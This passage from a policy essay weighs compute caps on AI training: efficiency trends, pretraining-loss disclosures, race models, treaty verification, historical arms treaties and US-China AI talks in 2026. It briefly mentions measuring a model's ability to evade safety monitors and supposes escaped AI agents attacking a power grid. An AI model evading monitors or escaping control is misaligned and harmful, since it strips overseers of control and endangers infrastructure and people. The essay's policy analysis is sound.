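Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency gains directly, though only in small models. They combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, an average of 1.9 times a year.

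Efficiency gains may be larger for big models, because some improvements work better at greater scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves about 10 percent of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If many improvements are like this, a cap would also slow progress in efficiency, since methods that help only above the cap would be useless.

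Experiments also need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In the model, the growth rate of this length is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one would halve the other. But the model separates compute for experiments from compute for training, and a cap on single runs limits only the size of each run. A company could still use its data centers for thousands of smaller runs. The model also reflects trends up to 2025, before AI was doing much of the research.

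### Is efficiency improving faster now?

OpenAI published some of the best evidence on this question in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) disclosed how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining, the first stage of training. He wanted companies to use this measure for shared safety standards, and thought the need for such standards outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

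The measure is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. For example, you give a model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the next word, "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct word, averaged over a whole text. If the model gave every correct word a probability of 50 percent, its loss would be 0.69. At 60 percent, it would be 0.51, so a lower loss means better predictions.

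In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. They report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In relative terms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next word rose by about 2 percent a year in the earlier period and about 17 percent a year in the later one.

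This doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. OpenAI could have got the same result from ten times the compute and three times the efficiency, or from three times the compute and ten times the efficiency. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which the chart leaves out. Still, Cotra and colleagues note that under standard scaling laws, we would have expected a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in compute usually lowers loss by less than the one before. OpenAI's methods, its spending or the measurement must have changed.

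LessWrong user gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so that two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. OpenAI's figures fit this account. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If some of the later gains were delayed, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent pace. METR's two lines imply an average fall of roughly 0.05 a year between late 2022 and late 2026, which is about a third of the recent pace.

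The measurement could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI may also have started training its models on more code, which would improve their predictions of code more than their general ability.

General capability scores don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. METR presented it in a research note that had received less review than its usual reports.

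McCandlish's disclosure is more direct evidence about efficiency because it concerns compute. If a Claude model advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic did better than Grok 4, a model about a year older, with less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 used. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than progress over the year, since Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and the Grok estimate is rough. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research. Efficiency has therefore probably been improving at least as fast as the usually assumed three times a year, but no one outside the companies can yet estimate the rate reliably.

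### Compute that a limit on pretraining misses

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and it can improve a model enormously without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining the drawbacks of loss as a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

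| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two of Anthropic's objections: companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

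A loss limit has one advantage over a compute cap, which is that it doesn't weaken when more efficient training lets companies reach the same loss with less compute. This advantage applies only to pretraining. Kaplan would rather combine measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the danger, but they bring back the testing difficulties that make compute an attractive measure.

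A compute cap can include the compute used for reinforcement learning, and both plans from 2025 do this. *Keep the Future Human* also counts the compute used to prepare the data and, in distillation, the compute used to train the older model whose outputs the new one learns from. If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on the outputs of one trained with 9.5 × 10²⁶, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁷, which is over Aguirre's limit. But a regulator would have to know which older models had helped to make the new one.

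Companies can also use more compute to run a finished model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by having many copies work on the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures at about the time that companies began to do this and to use more reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because much of the recent progress depends on using a lot of compute, though Epoch AI also suggests that companies hadn't focused their training on that kind of test.

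Aguirre therefore adds a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running an AI system. This limit is generous, because reaching it would take 250,000 H100s at the rate in the chip table. Those chips would do 10²⁷ FLOP of work in less than four months.

A developer might also split a forbidden run across many sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which is why MIRI's draft lets people keep that many without monitoring. But a hundred sites with 16 chips each could do it in 18 days if they worked together perfectly, or 36 days if slow connections between them wasted half their time. The chips would cost $50 million. An inspector at any single site would find nothing illegal, so someone also has to track who is buying the chips and where they go.

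### When a cap brings rivals closer together

In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety can be no higher than *D*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss compute caps, so what follows is an inference from their model. It assumes that developers can still build dangerous AI under the cap.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from having more chips and 0.1 from better methods. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. A cap that makes everyone train at the same scale cuts the lead to 0.1, so the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The cap helps only if it also makes a rival's victory matter much less, so that enmity falls below 0.125.

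It could, if the best model anyone can train under the cap is only slightly more useful than the second best. Losing is then not much worse than winning, and *e* is small. But if a breakthrough in algorithms could still lead to AI that rapidly improves itself, losing would be about as bad as before, and the developers would be closer together in capability. They could then put their money and researchers into improving algorithms, which is harder for outsiders to watch than the construction of a data center.

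However, the lead might not shrink. Anthropic believes its advantage lies in efficiency, which a compute cap wouldn't reduce. Between states, the lead is more likely to shrink, as in the example, because American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI.

If the cap is low enough that no model trained under it can cause a disaster, the chance of disaster no longer depends on the leader's safety, and the calculation doesn't apply. MIRI is aiming for a cap this low. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, however, limits on resources can backfire when there are few firms. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers consider agreements to depart from their usual strategies when the race is especially dangerous, such as when skill matters little. A cap could create that kind of race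 by removing differences in compute, and companies might then need an agreement on safety as well.

### If the cap ends

A cap that everyone expects to end postpones the prize but does not remove it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If a company with that discount rate expects the cap to end in five years, a prize worth $100 billion at that time is worth about $22 billion to it now. The delay makes the incentive to hurry much weaker, but it is still large.

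Progress could jump when the cap ends. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP lasts five years while training efficiency triples annually and companies keep buying chips for other purposes. By the end, efficiency has risen 243-fold, so a run at the cap is equivalent to a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. On the day the cap is lifted, a company with enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run can start one equivalent to 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, a hundred times more than the cap allowed. Its safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study, and every competitor would have reason to start on the same day.

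If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar has already happened by accident on a smaller scale. The company's pretraining stalled for two years, then improved very quickly once it could use its accumulated research and spare computing power together. Raising a cap in small steps, with time to study the new models after each, would avoid most of the jump, as would limiting how many chips companies can accumulate.

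### Ways to tighten a cap

Regulators could offset a yearly tripling in efficiency by cutting the cap by two-thirds each year. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year, 1 × 10²³ after two, and 10²² after a little over four. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so regulators would by then have to police equipment that costs about half a million dollars and that many universities and small companies own. A falling cap can offset rapid efficiency gains for several years, but not indefinitely.

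Limiting the total number of chips in use would restrict experiments, reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as large training runs. But ordinary customers need the same chips, so a strict limit would restrict useful services along with dangerous research. Scher and colleagues want devices on the chips that can detect whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which would let more safe uses continue with fewer inspections. Until such devices work, inspectors would need regular physical access.

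The remaining option is to restrict research on making AI more capable, which MIRI's draft combines with its cap. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains from 3 times to 1.3 times a year, the cap could fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP over almost 18 years instead of four. But research leaves fewer traces than a data center, and MIRI's draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned work. Most of the gains Patel and Han measured came from better data, so a ban limited to new algorithms and model designs would have missed them. This suggests that regulators would also have to control how companies collect and filter text, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

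A cap on new training would leave companies with their existing models, which can help search for more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues meant their agreement to take effect before AI could automate AI research. They judged that it would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but warned that further advances could make it less effective.

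## Could a treaty end the race between states?

A compute cap can restrain both the United States and China only if both agree to it, and no court can force either to comply. A treaty would therefore last only if each government could detect cheating before the other gained an advantage from it, expected a serious response if it cheated itself, and was better off inside the treaty than outside.

### When cheating pays

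Suppose a state can gain *G* by secretly building a system that a treaty forbids. Inspectors have a chance *p* of catching it before it finishes, in which case it gains nothing and suffers a penalty *L*. The state does better by complying when

(1 − *p*)*G* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a state gains 100 by cheating undetected and loses 60 if caught, the chance of detection must be above 62.5 percent to deter it. At 70 percent, the expected gain from cheating is 30 and the expected penalty is 42, so the state complies.

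But a state that inspectors catch late doesn't lose everything. It still has its chips, its code and whatever its researchers have learned. Suppose the project takes 12 months, the gain builds up evenly, and the state keeps what it has gained by the time inspectors catch it. With the same 70 percent chance of detection, the timing decides the matter:

| If inspectors catch the project, they do so after | Expected gain from cheating | Expected penalty | What the state does |
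|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36 | 42 | complies |
| 3 months | 47.5 | 42 | cheats |
| 6 months | 65 | 42 | cheats |

The break-even point is just over two months.

Short projects are also more likely to finish undetected. Inspectors with a 10 percent chance of noticing a project in any month have a 72 percent chance of noticing it over 12 months, but only a 47 percent chance over six. If automated research halved the length of a secret project, a treaty that used to work could fail even if inspections stayed the same.

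The penalty deters cheating only if the cheat expects to suffer it. Punishing a great power is expensive, and a government might prefer to ignore the violation. If the cheat expects only an even chance of being punished once caught, the expected penalty falls from 60 to 30, and the required chance of detection rises to 77 percent. Treaties can make a response more likely by making it automatic. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" clause that let a single party restore United Nations sanctions without a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, though Russia and China refused to recognize the result.

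If the forbidden system would let its owner dominate everyone else, nobody could punish the owner afterward, and *L* would be close to zero. The other states would have to find the project in time to stop it.

Inspectors will sometimes suspect an innocent state too. Suppose the inspectors with a 72 percent chance of catching a year-long project also have a 3 percent chance each month of raising a false alarm about a complying state. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 31 percent. If a government initially sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating, an alarm during that year should raise its estimate only to about 21 percent. That wouldn't justify abandoning the treaty, so the treaty would need a quick way to follow up, such as the right to demand an inspection at short notice.

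### How inspectors could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten ways of checking an AI treaty by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Satellites need none, inspectors need permission to enter, and some methods need special chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), a more technical survey, finds that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features built into the chips, two are monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers.

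Inspections could start at the factory, because so few companies make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number when it leaves the production line and later check that the chip is where its owner says it is. Small gaps in these records could hide a large training run. If a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and 3 percent are missing from the records, those 30,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under 100 days. If only 1 percent are missing, the same run would take 290 days, giving inspectors much longer to find it. The records would also have to cover chips sold before the treaty, smuggled chips and chips made in China, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

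A chip's response time can help prove its location. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of it. The check can't establish the chip's exact location, and a smuggler might extract the secret key the chip uses to identify itself.

The next step is to look for undeclared data centers. Satellites can spot construction, cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors can then visit, count the chips and compare the electricity bill with the declared use. They will learn little about what the chips are computing, though, because the same hardware can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

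To check whether developers are complying with a treaty, inspectors have to monitor the training runs themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model), proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model's weights. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether they got the same weights. Suppose a developer divides a run into 200 segments and lies about ten of them. Inspectors who repeat 30 segments at random have an 81 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. The repeated work would take 15 percent of the original compute, and inspectors would have to be prevented from stealing the model while they did it. Neither side trusts the other's hardware, so each would want the checks done on hardware it trusts.

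Another approach is to use a device that limits traffic between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips serving customers, so the device could block training while still allowing service. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time writing answers, so the traffic can look a lot like ordinary service.

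People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. If each person has a 0.2 percent chance per month of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one does so in the first month is 63 percent with 500 people, but only about 10 percent with 50. Whistleblowers may therefore become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people who could report it. On the other hand, Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms-control agreements. For example, it might search satellite images and customs records faster than human staff could.

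These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What states or companies can already do | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Keep sales records, count chips, estimate a chip's location with software | Reliable records of older and smuggled chips, access to every factory |
| Data-center inspection | Find large sites by satellite, visit them by agreement | A treaty that gives inspectors access, ways to find small or buried sites |
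| Monitoring of training runs | Inspect a company's logs if it cooperates | Tamper-resistant devices and confidential checks that rivals would both trust |
| Intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and satellites | Ways to share evidence without exposing its source |
| Whistleblowers | Interview staff, protect those who come forward at home | Protection for people in countries that punish them |

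Five methods that each had a 30 percent chance of catching a project would together have an 83 percent chance if they were independent, but they aren't entirely independent. A state that makes its own chips and installs them in a tunnel would evade both the chip accounts and the satellites, although it would still have to keep its engineers from revealing the project.

Baker and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that nobody had yet built or stress-tested some of the technology. A first treaty could limit only what inspectors can already count, such as very large data centers, and add rules about training as the devices improve.

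### Battleships and germs

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, during an expensive race to build battleships. They agreed to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions, and limited the total tonnage each could keep. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, and Japan 315,000.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but it restrained battleship building for over a decade, largely because battleships take years to build in shipyards that outsiders can see. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it could hardly afford the race, and partly because the Americans and British promised in return not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

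Competition then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size and guns but not their number. The navies built them right up to the limit of 10,000 tons. A second treaty in 1930 capped cruisers too. But many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The limits on battleship numbers lapsed at the end of 1936.

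An AI treaty would have the same trouble with ratios. The United States would lose its advantage under an equal limit on computing power, while China would have to accept second place indefinitely under a limit that kept the present proportions. A notice period is worth copying because it gives the other parties time to prepare for a withdrawal. Two years might be too long for AI, though, since a state that had decided to leave could do a lot of preparatory research in that time.

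The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was more ambitious because it banned an entire class of weapons. But it had no inspectors either, and germs are much easier to hide than battleships. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons program, much of it behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

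Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, yet the first senior scientist to describe it to the West didn't defect until 1989. If each person had had a 0.2 percent chance of exposing the program each month, somebody would have done so almost immediately, so the whistleblower example is probably much too optimistic for a closed society.

Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefense laboratories. AI companies could make the same two complaints about inspections.

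Today's largest training runs are hard to hide, as battleships were, because they need huge buildings and scarce parts. If better methods make it possible to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, AI work will become easier to hide, as biological weapons work is. A treaty should therefore be easier to verify now than later, even though monitoring devices will improve.

### Keeping a lead without a treaty

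Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls do not require China's consent or inspectors in its data centers. The US government tightened them again on November 16, 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

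Export controls can give American developers more time for safety work, but this helps only if they use the time that way. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, a growing share of the world's chips will come from factories that American officials can't audit, which would make it harder to account for chips under any later treaty.

Some people would trade away the controls, offering China better chips in return for commitments on safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States should reject any such deal, and that a grand bargain to relax the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. The obvious weakness of a chips-for-safety deal is that China could break its promises, which nobody can yet check, and keep the chips. But a treaty has to leave China better off, and cheaper access to chips is one of the few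 things the United States could offer that China clearly wants. Releasing the chips in stages, as inspectors confirmed each commitment, would reduce the risk from broken promises but not remove it.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a different kind of restraint. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make a bid for dominance through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and hidden cyberattacks on the training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centers.

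Hendrycks and colleagues think a situation like this already exists, because large data centers are easy targets. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centers far from cities. Sabotage is only one part of their plan, which also includes controls on chips and a stronger domestic supply of them.

How well the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on how much the sabotage would destroy. Suppose a project costs 20 and its prize is worth 100. Saboteurs would need more than an 80 percent chance of permanently wrecking the project to make it a bad investment. If they could only delay it by a year, a government that discounts the future at 30 percent a year would still value the prize at 77. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges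 around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and carried on. Saboteurs of an AI project would probably have to strike repeatedly, while their rival learned to protect itself.

States would also have to know when to strike. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't easily tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could miss a breakthrough that needed little new hardware or attack a project that posed no threat. Rendall and colleagues warn that covert sabotage could also lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation, because one might not know that the other's hackers had already compromised its systems.

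The inspections that a treaty needs would also make this kind of deterrence safer, since a government that can see what a rival is doing has less reason to bomb a data center on a guess. A treaty also needs penalties, and sabotage might be one of them, as a last resort against a project that other measures had failed to stop. If states rely on sabotage instead of an agreement, each side decides alone which projects are forbidden.

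### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, with different aims. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier talks on climate, while the United States treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

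That November, both sides did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement covers a single use of AI and doesn't slow the race to build more capable systems. Some nuclear powers may not observe even this limit. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, and think weaker states that are losing ground might find automation appealing.

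Talks resumed under Trump. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". This is an easier subject than racing, because neither government wants terrorists to have its models and neither has to slow down to prevent it. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). The first session took place in September, as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese commerce ministry's account).

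Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a formal agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese version, lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

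The White House described almost the same terms but called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the talks aren't limited to AI far beyond human ability. The White House also said the next exchange would happen "by" November, where the Chinese version had "in".

The Chinese list contains no limit on computing power or capability, no inspections and no change to export controls. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The agreement does not help meet the compliance condition, because it does not yet set any restrictions that either side could violate and makes cheating neither easier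 to detect nor more damaging to the cheater.

A channel for reporting incidents could still prevent a disaster. If escaped AI agents from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick and credible warning might persuade China that the US government hadn't ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months. The hotline may have helped, but the arms race continued, and their first treaty limiting missile defenses came only in 1972.

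On November 10 or shortly before, Bessent said that the two countries had established the dialogue and were still setting up the direct channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reports. China's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither government appears to have published any result from the separate AI exchange due that month.

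On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI. Xi has been calling for global rules, and in July he asked for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 policy statement, China also insisted on human control but opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold back other countries' AI. In effect, China's stated position is to support safety cooperation and object to export controls.

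Xi's endorsement of international rules doesn't show whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centers. He risks little by endorsing such rules while Trump is rejecting them, so an American offer to negotiate specific limits would be a better test of both governments.

A smaller step would be to agree on what the incident channel is for. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a simple but formal system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. It expects American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. It considers rough symmetry between the two sides the best protection against this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,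 tech disputes linger*).
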